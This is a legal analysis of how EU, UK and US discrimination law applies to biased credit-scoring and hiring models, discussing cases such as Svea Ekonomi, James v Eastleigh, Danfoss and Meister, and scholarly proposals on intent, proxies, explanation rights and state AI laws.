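Pressure for better explanations now also comes from outside the CFPB. In November 2026, the advocacy group Better Markets complained that a new AI framework from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, fails to address the risk that models will reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason. The group wants independent audits of lending models and a guaranteed explanation for every refusal that involves AI, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The audits would add more than the guarantee, because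 Regulation B already gives refused applicants a right to reasons. Without audits, few people outside a bank can tell whether those reasons are true.

From January 1, 2027, banks in Colorado must disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show people all the data the AI used to refuse them a loan or an account, and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). An applicant could then discover, for example, that the bank had recorded a two-year employment gap as four years.

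## The Finnish credit-scoring case: liability without proof of motive

In July 2015, a Finnish-speaking man in his thirties tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the finance company Svea Ekonomi turned him down. Neither Svea's records nor the credit register showed any missed payments. When he asked why, Svea first replied that it did not have to give a reason. It then said it had relied on a statistical score and conceded that such scores can differ considerably from an applicant's real circumstances, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*.

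The score depended on his sex, age, first language and place of residence. The system used population data to calculate how common bad credit histories were in each group, and gave fewer points to groups where they were more common. Men therefore got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers got fewer than Swedish speakers. Living in a sparsely populated area also counted against him. Svea never asked about his income. He would have qualified if he had been a woman, or if his first language had been Swedish.

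Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman took the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal. The tribunal ruled against Svea on March 21, 2018, according to the European Data Protection Board's notice *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*. It found direct discrimination on several grounds at once, according to *Algorithms in credit scoring*, a summary by Equinet, the network of European equality bodies. It gave Svea half a year to stop, the Finnish news service MTV Uutiset reported, and set a €100,000 fine that Svea would owe only if it disobeyed. The tribunal cannot award compensation, so the man would have had to seek it in a district court. Svea's country manager objected that no outside body should set the company's credit criteria, but Svea did not appeal.

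### Why Svea's motive did not matter

Direct discrimination is the European counterpart of disparate treatment. Finland's *Non-discrimination Act* (2014), in the Ministry of Justice's translation, defines it as treating someone less favorably than others in a comparable situation "on the grounds of personal characteristics". A separate statute covers sex discrimination. Probably nobody at Svea disliked men or Finnish speakers, and the ombudsman did not have to show that anyone did.

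Svea's purpose became relevant only when the company tried to justify the practice. Finnish law allows some differences in treatment if they serve an acceptable aim by proportionate means, but it allows differences based on ethnic origin only if legislation provides for them. The tribunal, as quoted in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2025), accepted that lending is a business and that checking creditworthiness is a legitimate aim. But the check had to concern the applicant's own credit history, income and assets, and Svea had judged the applicant solely by "the behaviour and characteristics of others".

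The tribunal also considered each trait separately. Svea had no evidence that living in a particular area indicated an individual resident's ability to repay. Scoring people by first language in effect separated them by ethnicity. EU law already prohibited insurers from using sex to set prices, even though sex helps to predict claims. Age might be relevant for young people with little credit history, but Svea had not used it in that way.

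Individual assessment and statistics are less distinct than the tribunal suggested. A model that uses income also predicts an applicant's behavior from how other people with similar incomes behaved. The better distinction is between facts about the applicant's finances and traits that the law protects.

Somebody had chosen to score the traits openly, so the case did not involve the difficulties of opaque software. An American court could probably have reached the same result on sex, because the scoring used it explicitly, as the rule in *Manhart* did. The other traits would have been harder, because US credit law allows some use of age in statistically sound scoring systems and protects first language only where it stands in for something like national origin. The two legal systems differ more when a rule does not mention the trait.

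### James v Eastleigh

In November 1985, a public swimming pool run by Eastleigh Borough Council in England was free for people who had reached the state pension age, which was 60 for women and 65 for men. Peter James and his wife were both 61, so she swam free and he had to pay 75 pence. The council wanted to help people living on pensions, and the Court of Appeal thought this aim meant that it had not discriminated because of sex. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, disagreed by three votes to two. It held that the council had discriminated, whatever its aim, because James would have swum free if he had been a woman.

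The council's rule did not mention sex, but it used the pension age, which was lower for women. Among people aged 60 to 64, only men had to pay. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) explain in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* that British judges now look for this "exact correspondence" between a rule and a trait. Everyone the rule disadvantages must be a man, even if it leaves some men unaffected. Once a claimant proves direct discrimination, UK law generally allows no justification, with specific exceptions such as some uses of age in financial services. Finnish law would have let the council argue that its policy was proportionate.

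Asking whether someone of the other sex would have been treated differently does not settle every case. Weerts and colleagues describe a British employee whose manager dismissed her after their romantic relationship ended. She argued that he would not have dismissed a man. She lost because the tribunal found that the breakup was the reason for her dismissal and her sex was only part of the background. The protected trait, or something inseparable from it, must have significantly influenced the decision.

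European courts recognize a second kind of direct discrimination, in which the rule is neutral but a protected trait influences the decision maker's thinking, even subconsciously. Courts must then ask why the person acted, but the claimant does not have to prove hostility or a conscious plan.

The EU Court of Justice took a similar approach to a neutral rule in *CHEZ* (2015). A Bulgarian electricity company had mounted its meters about six meters above the ground in a mainly Roma district, but at eye level elsewhere. It said the height prevented tampering. The Court held that a shopkeeper in the district could sue even though she was not Roma, and that the practice was direct discrimination if the company had adopted or kept it for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most of the residents. Someone disadvantaged by a model that uses postcodes could rely on this ruling even if she did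 not belong to the group concerned, but she might still need evidence of why the company used postcodes.

### Who has to prove what

The company usually holds that evidence. *Danfoss* (1989) is the leading case on companies whose methods are opaque. The Danish manufacturer Danfoss paid everyone in a grade the same basic wage and added individual supplements for things such as flexibility, training and seniority. Employees could not tell how it calculated the supplements. Their union showed that among 157 workers, women earned on average 6.85% less than men.

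The EU Court of Justice held that if a pay system totally lacks transparency, and women's average pay is lower across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that it did not discriminate. Otherwise the women could never enforce their right to equal pay. The Court added that if Danfoss used the flexibility supplement to reward work quality, and women consistently got less of it, then Danfoss must have misapplied it, because it was inconceivable that women's work was generally worse.

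That last point is useful for challenging a model trained on managers' ratings. In the earlier example of employees living in North and South, biased ratings made the biased model look accurate. Under the reasoning in *Danfoss*, a consistent gap in the ratings would itself be a reason to distrust them.

EU legislation later applied a shifting burden of proof to discrimination cases generally. Under the Finnish act, which is typical, the claimant presents facts that support an assumption of discrimination, and the other side must then prove that it did not break the law. In *KKO:2018:39* (2018), the Supreme Court of Finland applied this rule to the case of a woman whom a company had not hired, allegedly because of obesity. Once she had raised a presumption of discrimination based on health, the company had to show that only objective, non-discriminatory factors explained its choice. In the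 United States, by contrast, the burden of persuasion stays with the plaintiff.

An opaque model does not shift the burden of proof by itself, because the workers in *Danfoss* had also shown a difference in pay. *Algorithms, apps & artificial intelligence 2*, by the London barristers' chambers Cloisters, nevertheless suggests that claimants could rely on *Danfoss* when they cannot find out how software works.

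A rejected applicant rarely knows how other applicants fared. Galina Meister, a Russian-born software developer, applied twice to the German company Speech Design in 2006. Her qualifications matched the advertisement, but the company never interviewed her, and it did not tell her why or whether it had hired someone else. She alleged discrimination based on sex, age and ethnic origin. In *Meister* (2012), the EU Court of Justice held that discrimination law gave her no right to that information, but that a court could count the company's refusal to disclose anything among the facts that raise a presumption of discrimination. *Algorithmic discrimination at work* (Kelly-Lyth, 2023) cites the case as a sign that EU law may cover managers' unconscious bias.

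*Meister* gives a company an incentive to answer an applicant's questions, but not necessarily to answer them well. A company could send every applicant a generated explanation and then deny that it had refused to disclose anything. The ruling concerned a company that disclosed nothing, so it leaves open how a court should treat an explanation unconnected to the decision.

### The argument that some biased models discriminate directly

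European scholars have mostly treated biased models as a problem of indirect discrimination, the counterpart of disparate impact. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the company can show that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms*, Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2022) argue that this view is too narrow because some biased models discriminate directly. If they are right, a company usually cannot defend such a model by showing that it is accurate or useful.

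In a later article, Kelly-Lyth describes the two forms this could take. In the first, the model uses something inseparable from a trait, as when it lowers an applicant's score because she went to a girls' school. In the second, the model has learned from recruiters who unconsciously favored men. Such a recruiter discriminates directly, so an employer that automates the habit should also be liable for direct discrimination.

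She also argues that the employer is liable whatever anyone there was thinking. If its paper scoring sheet took five points off for a girls' school, the clerk's state of mind would be irrelevant, and the same should be true of software. On this view, it does not matter whether the employer built the model or bought it. The Svea case is consistent with this view. AlgorithmWatch says an outside provider supplied the score, while Sargeant and Magnusson describe the scoring system as internal, but Svea refused the credit and the tribunal held it responsible.

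For the first form, Weerts and colleagues propose a test with two parts:

- **Proxy capacity:** the fact that the model uses must be inextricably linked to the trait. A correlation is not enough. The person must be able to say that the fact would not apply to her if she did not have the trait, as a pregnant woman can.
- **Proxy use:** the model must actually use the fact in a way that leaves her worse off. An expert can check by changing the fact and running the model again.

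They tried the first part on a public dataset of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. One column gave each person's relationship to the head of the household. Of the 19,716 people listed as "husband", all but one were men, and of the 2,331 listed as "wife", all but three were women. A model that penalized wives would almost certainly meet the test. Yet on the researchers' overall measure, this column was only modestly associated with sex. By their counts, knowing the relationship removes about 43% of the uncertainty about a person's sex, because categories such as "own child" include many people of both sexes. A developer who looked only at the overall measure could miss the proxy.

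Facts may also form a proxy in combination. If a boys' school began admitting girls in 2000, having attended it identifies someone as male only if they attended before 2000.

Weerts and colleagues acknowledge that courts have not drawn a clear line. The British requirement of exact correspondence is stricter than the EU Court of Justice's approach. In *WABE* (2021), the EU court said that an employer's ban on large, conspicuous political, philosophical or religious signs could be direct discrimination because some religions require head coverings, even though such a ban would also affect someone wearing a large political badge. But the same court had held in *Jyske Finans* (2017) that a person's country of birth does not by itself establish ethnic origin.

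*Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination* (Campbell and Smith, 2022) argues instead that direct discrimination occurs when a decision maker regards someone's protected trait as a reason to treat that person badly. A company that did not know what its model had learned would seem to fall outside this definition. The council in *James* might too, since it regarded a person's pension status, not his sex, as the reason to charge him. The definition may capture what is distinctive about prejudice, but it is hard to reconcile with how British courts decide these cases.

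A more practical difficulty is that an employer might be unable to tell whether its model has copied human bias. In the North and South example, the model gives applicants from North the same extra points whether managers rated Black employees unfairly or employees from South had a worse commute. Under Adams-Prassl and colleagues' argument, using the first model would be direct discrimination, with almost no defense, while using the second would be indirect discrimination at most.

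In a similar example from Kelly-Lyth, a company's clients prefer men, so a model that predicts sales accurately may be predicting sex. She argues that the boundary between direct and indirect discrimination was never clear, and that the difficulty of discovering people's real reasons concealed this. Investigators can examine a model's training data more thoroughly than a manager's mind. That is a good answer to the objection that nobody could prove such a claim, but a less persuasive reason to deny the employer a defense when the data is consistent with two histories.

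The argument about inseparable proxies has firmer support because it applies *James* to a new kind of rule. Sargeant and Magnusson found no reported UK decision on algorithmic discrimination in a setting like Svea's, so British courts have yet to say how far they would extend *James*.

### The right to an explanation

Data protection law may give an applicant the information that discrimination law did not give Meister. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. According to the EDPB notice, Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman used these rules to order Svea to tell a complainant how its automated system worked and what part it played in the credit decision.

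In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the EU Court of Justice explained what the right requires. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer's finances as too weak. The Court held that the person must receive a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. Telling the person how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the court or data protection authority, which weighs the competing interests.

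An explanation of that kind resembles a swap test, and an applicant can learn more from it than from an American credit notice, which lists factors but not how much each one mattered. The words "actually applied" suggest that a plausible generated reason unconnected to the calculation would not comply. But the company may choose which changes to report. If it tells the warehouse applicant only that two more years' experience would have helped, she learns nothing about the effect of her sex.

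The right also covers only decisions made solely by automated means. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court had already held that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. An employer could still argue that a manager properly considered the application.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act partly closes that gap. Someone significantly and adversely affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a human made the final call. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness. The article does not expressly require the explanation to compare the person with someone of another sex or race.

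Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 86 applies from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems, until December 2, 2027 at the latest for those used in hiring and credit. The proposal would postpone the provision that determines which systems are high-risk, but not Article 86 itself. Where that postponement applies, a company could argue that Article 86's right to an explanation has no practical effect until the postponed provision applies.

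### One rejection under two systems

Suppose the warehouse company's model has learned to deduct 25 points from graduates of one college, which has only ever admitted women. Nobody at the company knows this. The applicant gets 50 points for experience and 20 for her safety certificate, but she went to that college, so she loses 25 and ends up with 45, below the pass mark of 50.

| Step | Title VII in the United States | EU and UK law |
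|---|---|---|
| She asks why she was rejected | The company need not answer | EU data law may entitle her to an explanation, and silence may count against the company |
| She makes her first showing | She was qualified and rejected, and the company kept looking | She needs facts that suggest discrimination, such as the deduction or a gap in pass rates |
| The company responds | It states a lawful reason, and she must prove discrimination | It must prove that it did not discriminate |
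| It shows that nobody knew about the deduction | Her disparate treatment claim probably fails | This is no defense if the college is inseparable from sex |
| It shows that the model predicts performance well | This can help it answer a disparate impact claim | This is no defense to direct discrimination |

A qualified applicant may find the first showing easier to make in the United States, because she can often make it without knowing anything about the model. European law helps her more once she discovers the deduction.

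Disparate impact might not help her in the United States. If only 10 of 1,000 female applicants attended the college, the deduction can lower women's pass rate by at most one percentage point, which is unlikely to count as a significant disparity. A direct discrimination claim does not depend on how many other women the rule affects, just as James did not need to show that the price of a swim kept men out of the pool.

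The result changes if the model instead penalizes her for a two-year employment gap. Men have gaps too, so a gap does not correspond exactly to sex. She would probably have to claim indirect discrimination, and the company could try to justify the deduction. Scholars disagree about how much the company would have to prove. According to Kelly-Lyth, the legal scholar Philipp Hacker thinks an employer can rely on a model's predictive accuracy without explaining why each factor matters. Kelly-Lyth replies that courts could demand such an explanation, since a model trained on data from an unequal workplace may only be predicting whom biased managers will promote.

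## Proposals for judging intent when a model decides

A European court can find direct discrimination without deciding what anyone intended. American courts usually look for intent, and legal scholars disagree about what should happen when a model rejects someone because of race even though no person intended it.

One of the 30 applicants from the earlier scoring example can serve as a test case for the proposals. The company's model gave him two points fewer than it would have given the same file under a name more common among white people, and those two points kept him below the pass mark. Suppose the company bought the model from a vendor, and nobody at either business wanted or knew about this result.

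### Treating the model's choice as the employer's

Title VII forbids an employer to reject people "because of" race, and that phrase does not mention motive. The simplest proposal, associated with the employment law scholar Charles Sullivan and his *Employing AI* (2018), is to treat the model's use of race as the employer's own. The company used the model to decide, and race changed the model's result, so the company rejected the applicant because of race. On this view, the applicant wins back pay and damages.

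Harned and Wallach take nearly the same position in *Stretching Human Laws to Apply to Machines* (2020). They point out that intentional discrimination under Title VII does not require "ill will, enmity, or hostility", a phrase from *Ferrill v. Parker Group* (1999). In that case, a telemarketing company assigned Black employees to call Black voters because it thought the calls would work better. Harned and Wallach regard a model as the employer's policy. If race is among its inputs, anyone with access can see it, and the model is direct evidence of discrimination, as a written rule would be.

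But the telemarketing company knew that it was assigning work by race, even though it acted without hostility. The company in the test case does not know about the deduction. *Ferrill* therefore does not settle whether a company can intend a deduction it is unaware of, and a court could say that it cannot.

If a manager secretly marked down applicants with Black-sounding names, the company would be liable even if its directors did not know. The manager, unlike a model, has a state of mind that the law can attribute to the company. To address this difference, *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes letting courts weigh a set of factors and treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the system a legal person. The paper relies on experiments in which autonomous AI agents persisted in pursuing goals and formed strategies. That evidence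 fits an agent that runs a whole recruitment drive better than a formula that deducts two points from an applicant's score.

The reply is persuasive about fairness, and Title VII already limits how harsh the result would be by allowing punitive damages only for malice or reckless indifference. But the reply is a poor prediction of what trial judges will do, because the court dismissed Derek Mobley's intent claim against Workday even though he alleged that the company knew about its tools' effects.

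Attribution also becomes harder to defend when the model uses a proxy instead of a name. Harned and Wallach quote two scholars who argue that choosing people by race is the same act as inferring their race from a zip code and then choosing by that. Harned and Wallach would make an exception for facts that are clearly relevant to the job. In 2012, Xerox was using software from Evolv that recommended applicants without receiving their race. The distance from home to work was one of the software's best predictors of how long someone would stay, but it can reveal race because of where people live. Xerox had to withhold the distance as well. Yet a long commute is a plausible reason to quit, so Harned and Wallach's exception might have allowed Xerox to keep using the distance.

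In *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026) doubt that the Supreme Court would treat proxies as racial classification. They cite *Hernandez v. New York* (1991), in which a prosecutor removed Spanish-speaking Latinos from a jury because he doubted that they would accept the official interpreter's version of the testimony. The Court considered this reason race neutral, even though it could exclude a great many Latinos. *Hernandez* was a constitutional case, but judges may well read Title VII the same way.

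If a model's use of race counts as the employer's own, so does any use of race to make the model fairer. Harned and Wallach propose a compromise in which developers use race during training to find and reduce bias, but the finished model never receives an applicant's race. They compare this to the audits employers already run using data on their workers' race and sex. The comparison is weaker than it was in 2020, because the Justice Department now treats even a race-neutral change as suspect if its purpose is to alter the racial balance.

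### Looking for the people behind the model

In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein separate the algorithm that scores applicants from the process that trains it. They look for intent in the human choices in that process, such as what the model should predict and which past cases it learns from. If companies have to keep their data and training records, a court can examine each choice and see what a different one would have produced.

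In the test case, the applicant's lawyer would ask why the model received names, since a name is no evidence of how well someone will do a job. If an engineer kept the names because they helped to screen out Black applicants, this is ordinary disparate treatment carried out with software. If nobody gave the names any thought, there is no discriminatory purpose to find and the intent claim fails, which is the outcome on the facts as stated.

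Banks and colleagues call the intent standard "unworkable, if not incoherent" for people who develop or use AI, because complex systems are hard to explain in a way that would reveal what a person intended. This conflates explaining a model's output with proving a person's intent. A lawyer may be unable to explain how a model with billions of parameters reached a score and still be able to prove, from emails and test results, why someone chose one version over another.

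A better objection is that the relevant choices may be spread across many people. With a language model, thousands of people wrote its training text, a developer trained it for general use, a vendor wrote the screening instructions, and the employer added a job description. Each may have contributed to the bias without meaning to reject anyone. In *Staub*, the Court refused to combine one employee's bias with another's decision when the biased employee did not intend the result, so a court seems unlikely to add up the contributions of strangers. Kleinberg and his co-authors' method is still useful for investigating a case, because nobody can know that the people involved were innocent before examining what they did.

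### Replacing intent with a standard of care

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, worry that if liability depends on intent and software has none, companies could escape liability by using software. They argue that the law should regulate AI with two methods it already uses for people and corporations. One is to presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The other is to require reasonable care from the people who design, maintain and use the program, even where holding a human actor liable would require proof that they acted with purpose, knowledge or recklessness.

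Their two worked examples are defamation and copyright. If a language model generates false claims that a real person committed crimes, they would treat the model as a defectively designed product rather than as a careless journalist. Its designers would have to choose training material carefully, test the model thoroughly, filter harmful output and keep the system up to date. In hiring, the equivalent would probably include running swap tests with the employer's actual instructions and repeating them whenever the vendor changes the model.

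The two methods lead to different arguments in the test case. Under a duty of care, the company would probably lose if it never tested the model, since a competent test would probably have found a deduction that affected 540 of 600 rejected files. If the bias had been subtler and a good test had missed it, the company would win, even though the applicant was rejected because of his race. Under the presumption of intent, careful testing is not automatically a defense, but the applicant must show that the result was foreseeable. Some bias is foreseeable in any hiring model, but it is harder to foresee which race the model will favor, because several experiments found that language models favored Black candidates.

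Neither method fits current doctrine, because foreseeing a harmful result is not enough under *Staub*, and even knowing about it is not enough under *Feeney*. Ayres and Balkin reply that the law demands proof of a person's actual state of mind mainly to protect liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), for example, the Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that a man who sent threatening messages had some awareness of how others would take them, because allowing convictions without that proof might deter lawful speech. A program has no liberty to protect and cannot be deterred from speaking. This is a good argument about programs, but a company can be deterred from using one, and Congress might reasonably care about that.

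Ayres and Balkin also say that nobody should get a lighter duty by substituting an AI agent for a human one. In hiring, this principle counts against the duty of care they propose. A company whose manager rejects a man because of his race owes him his lost pay, however carefully it trained the manager. If the company could defend itself by showing that it had tested its software carefully, it would have a lighter duty when it used software than when it used a manager. The presumption of intent fits the principle better, especially if courts require little proof of foreseeability.

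A duty of care, or the negligence rule that Páez suggests, would at least remove the reason *Staub* gives developers not to test their models. Either proposal would probably need new legislation, because Congress wrote a test of causation, not negligence, into Title VII.

### Relying on disparate impact

Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst concluded in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) that disparate treatment law would miss most bias that models learn from data, and that disparate impact was the better hope within Title VII. They were not very hopeful about disparate impact either, because an employer can defend a practice that predicts job performance, and developers build models to make such predictions.

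Banks and colleagues reach a similar conclusion ten years later, after a closed conference of AI researchers, company representatives and civil rights lawyers at Stanford in March 2026. They expect AI to produce racial disparities without intent or any formal use of race, so neither of the Supreme Court's two main constitutional tests will catch them. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, in *When Machines Discriminate* (2026), also calls the laws against disparate treatment inadequate for this kind of harm.

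The applicant in the test case would still probably lose an impact claim, because the deduction lowered the Black pass rate only from 43% to 40%. If white applicants pass at 43% and each group has 1,000 applicants, the three-point gap could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 in each group, chance would be very unlikely to explain the gap, but it would still be too small to count as a warning sign under the EEOC's guidelines. Disparate impact law addresses large disparities between groups, so it can miss a model that slightly lowers nearly every Black applicant's score because of race.

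Impact law has the opposite difficulty with accurate models. Suppose that, because of unequal access to training, 60 of 100 white applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants would do a job well, and a model identifies them perfectly. It selects Black applicants at only two-thirds the rate of white applicants. To select 50 from each group, the company would have to reject ten white applicants who would do well and accept ten Black applicants who would not. This would close the gap, but all the mistaken rejections would fall on white applicants. Banks and colleagues argue that impact law gives judges little guidance on such trade-offs. They also expect the trade-offs to become more common, because older barriers to employment often caused both disparities and mistakes, while a better model may reduce mistakes and increase disparities.

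Banks and colleagues mainly fear that the Supreme Court will forbid the attention to race that disparate impact law requires, so that retraining a model to narrow a racial gap would itself count as discrimination. The Court has been moving in that direction. Weeks after *Louisiana v. Callais*, the 2026 voting rights decision, a majority referred with approval to "our colorblind Constitution", which they say it had never done before. They respond that attending to unequal effects is legitimate and that lawyers should defend it, though a plaintiff who sues now can't be sure a court will agree.

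The danger is smaller in the test case, because the company could withhold names from the model. That change treats every applicant alike and should not reduce accuracy, unless the names helped predict biased ratings.

### Do algorithms make discrimination easier to prove?

Pauline Kim, in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017), warned that data mining can obscure the basis on which employers make decisions. The Leadership Conference, in *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI*, goes further, saying that opacity makes it "impossible to detect" whether a model uses protected characteristics. Yunsieg Kim and Eisler, in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* (2026), argue that this common view is backwards and that disparate impact law works better against algorithms than against people, for three reasons.

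An algorithm applies the same criteria to every résumé, while a manager may judge the same one differently when he is tired, so any pattern in an algorithm's results is easier to see. An algorithm is also a single practice that a court can identify. In *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Dukes* (2011), about 1.5 million women could not sue together because thousands of managers had used their discretion over pay and promotion in different ways. The judge in Mobley's case, by contrast, called Workday's system a "unified policy". An outsider with access can also run an algorithm again, and an expert can remove an input or substitute a simpler model and measure whether the alternative causes less disparity, which nobody can do with a manager's judgment.

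Kim and Eisler call the third property flatness. A model performs one uniform calculation, however complicated, whereas a manager's decision mixes official criteria, unconscious bias, office politics and mood. Even if nobody can follow the calculation, a plaintiff in an impact case only has to compare the model's inputs with its outputs. Opacity may even hurt the employer, which has to show that the model is job related and will struggle to do so if it cannot say what the model relies on.

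They explain the shortage of successful lawsuits by a lack of information. Applicants often don't know that an algorithm screened them, and they see only their own results. Kim and Eisler therefore want better ways to detect discrimination before any new rules about what counts as discrimination:

- **Testers.** Researchers or advocates would submit invented applications. The Supreme Court let a tester sue over housing discrimination in *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), after a landlord's agent gave her false information about vacancies. A federal judge held in 2020 that creating fictitious profiles for this kind of research does not violate the federal computer-hacking statute.
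- **Reports.** Employers, lenders and landlords that use algorithms would have to report their results by race, sex and other protected traits, much as large employers already report the makeup of their workforces to the EEOC.
- **Audits.** Regulators could demand a system's overall results for each group without seeing its source code.

Much of the disagreement is about timing. Before a lawsuit, an applicant usually knows less about a model than about a manager she has met, but after discovery her expert can learn far more about the model. The Leadership Conference's word "impossible" is too strong even before a lawsuit, since Wendy Pincus exposed iTutorGroup's age limit by submitting two applications. However, she knew which company to test, and its rule was simple.

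Kim and Eisler's argument is also about impact, so it does not make intent easier to prove. Their third property makes it harder. They say that judges who distrust disparate impact should welcome claims against algorithms, because such claims use statistics to "smoke out" hidden discrimination. But if a model has no motives, as they also say, a disparity in its results reveals a motive only if someone can trace the disparity to a person. Under the Justice Department's reading of impact law, the applicant in the test case would still be unable to show the intent that his statistics are supposed to reveal.

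### Whether the argument holds for language models

Kim and Eisler call algorithms' outputs "deterministic and reproducible". That description fits a scoring formula well but is often untrue of language models, as they acknowledge elsewhere in the essay. They answer that although single results vary, a model draws them from a fixed distribution, so patterns across many applicants stay stable. They cite the experiment on about 361,000 résumés, in which the disparities were consistent.

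That is enough for a claim about a group, provided the distribution stays fixed, which it does only while the employer keeps the same model version, instructions and settings. But vendors replace models, and recruiters rewrite instructions. If the old version is no longer available, an expert would be testing a different practice from the one that rejected the applicant.

Karvonen and Marks found that details about the employer can create a racial gap, so the instructions also affect what counts as one practice. Suppose two employers use the same language model, and each has 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants. With the first employer's instructions, the model passes 55% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants. With the second's, the figures are reversed. If the vendor's product is tested across both employers, it passes 50% of each group, although each employer has a ten-point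 gap. A plaintiff therefore needs to challenge the model together with one employer's instructions, which brings back some of the variation that defeated the women in *Wal-Mart*. This is less of a problem in a lawsuit against a single employer than in a nationwide case against a vendor.

Repeatability helps less with one person's claim, because proof that a name raises the risk of rejection may not show that the name caused that person's rejection.

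Flatness is also doubtful. A language model performs the same kind of calculation on every file, but it may not give the same fact the same weight each time. It may treat an employment gap as serious in one résumé and ignore it in another, depending on the surrounding words. The model is also often only one step in the process, where other software extracts the facts and a recruiter reads the result. Banks and colleagues expect human and AI decisions to become so intertwined that it may be impossible to distinguish them.

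Kim and Eisler are therefore partly right about language models. An expert can submit the same résumé to a model 1,000 times, which is impossible with a manager. If the employer has preserved the model's setup, this testing makes it easier to prove that race affects its decisions across many applicants. It helps much less in proving why a particular applicant was rejected, and it can't show that anyone wanted to reject him.

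### State laws that avoid the question

Some states have begun to regulate what AI systems do, although scholars still disagree about intent. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Developments in the Law*, regulation of AI bias most often focuses on a system's outputs, with duties to test, audit, report on or adjust the system based on its results.

Illinois takes the most direct approach, judging an employer's use of AI by its effect. Kim and Eisler quote its statute, which makes it a civil rights violation for an employer to use AI that "has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination" based on protected classes. The provision took effect on January 1, 2026. It also forbids employers to use zip codes as a proxy for a protected class and requires them to tell employees when they use AI for employment decisions.

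The applicant in the test case has a stronger claim under this statute than under Title VII, because the word "effect" lets him rely on the swap test without finding anyone who meant to reject him. But the statute refers to the effect on "employees", so a company might argue that it excludes applicants, although the same provision expressly covers recruitment and hiring. The statute also leaves unclear whether one person's rejection is enough or he must show a disparity between groups. If courts require a disparity, his three-point gap would be a problem again.

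California's Civil Rights Council took a different approach in employment regulations effective October 1, 2025. The regulations prohibit employers from using an automated decision system that discriminates on a protected basis, subject to the usual defenses. Evidence that an employer tested for bias, or failed to, is relevant to both the claim and the defense, as are the quality of the tests and the employer's response to the results. This brings much of Ayres and Balkin's standard of care into discrimination law without making carelessness itself unlawful. Employers must also keep automated-decision data for four years, which makes it more likely that an expert can reconstruct how an applicant was rejected.

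California's separate privacy rules require risk assessments for some uses of personal data. Kim and Eisler point out that these rules do not require companies to file their results by group, so even the regulator would not routinely see how a company's model treats people of different races.

In 2026, Connecticut limited how far a company can defend itself by blaming AI. Such a limit rules out the excuse that failed in the humanities grants case, but it does not by itself change what the applicant has to prove. If his claim requires intent, he still has to find a person who had that intent or persuade a court to attribute the model's choice to the company.

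The federal government may challenge state laws that base liability on effects. Banks and colleagues note that President Trump's April 2025 order against disparate impact also told officials to explore whether federal law overrides such state protections. An executive order cannot override a state statute on its own, and Title VII preserves state discrimination laws unless they require or permit something that Title VII forbids. The government would therefore have to argue that Illinois's law pushes employers to make decisions based on race. That argument has some force when a company retrains its model to reach a particular racial balance, but very little when a company stops showing its model applicants' names.
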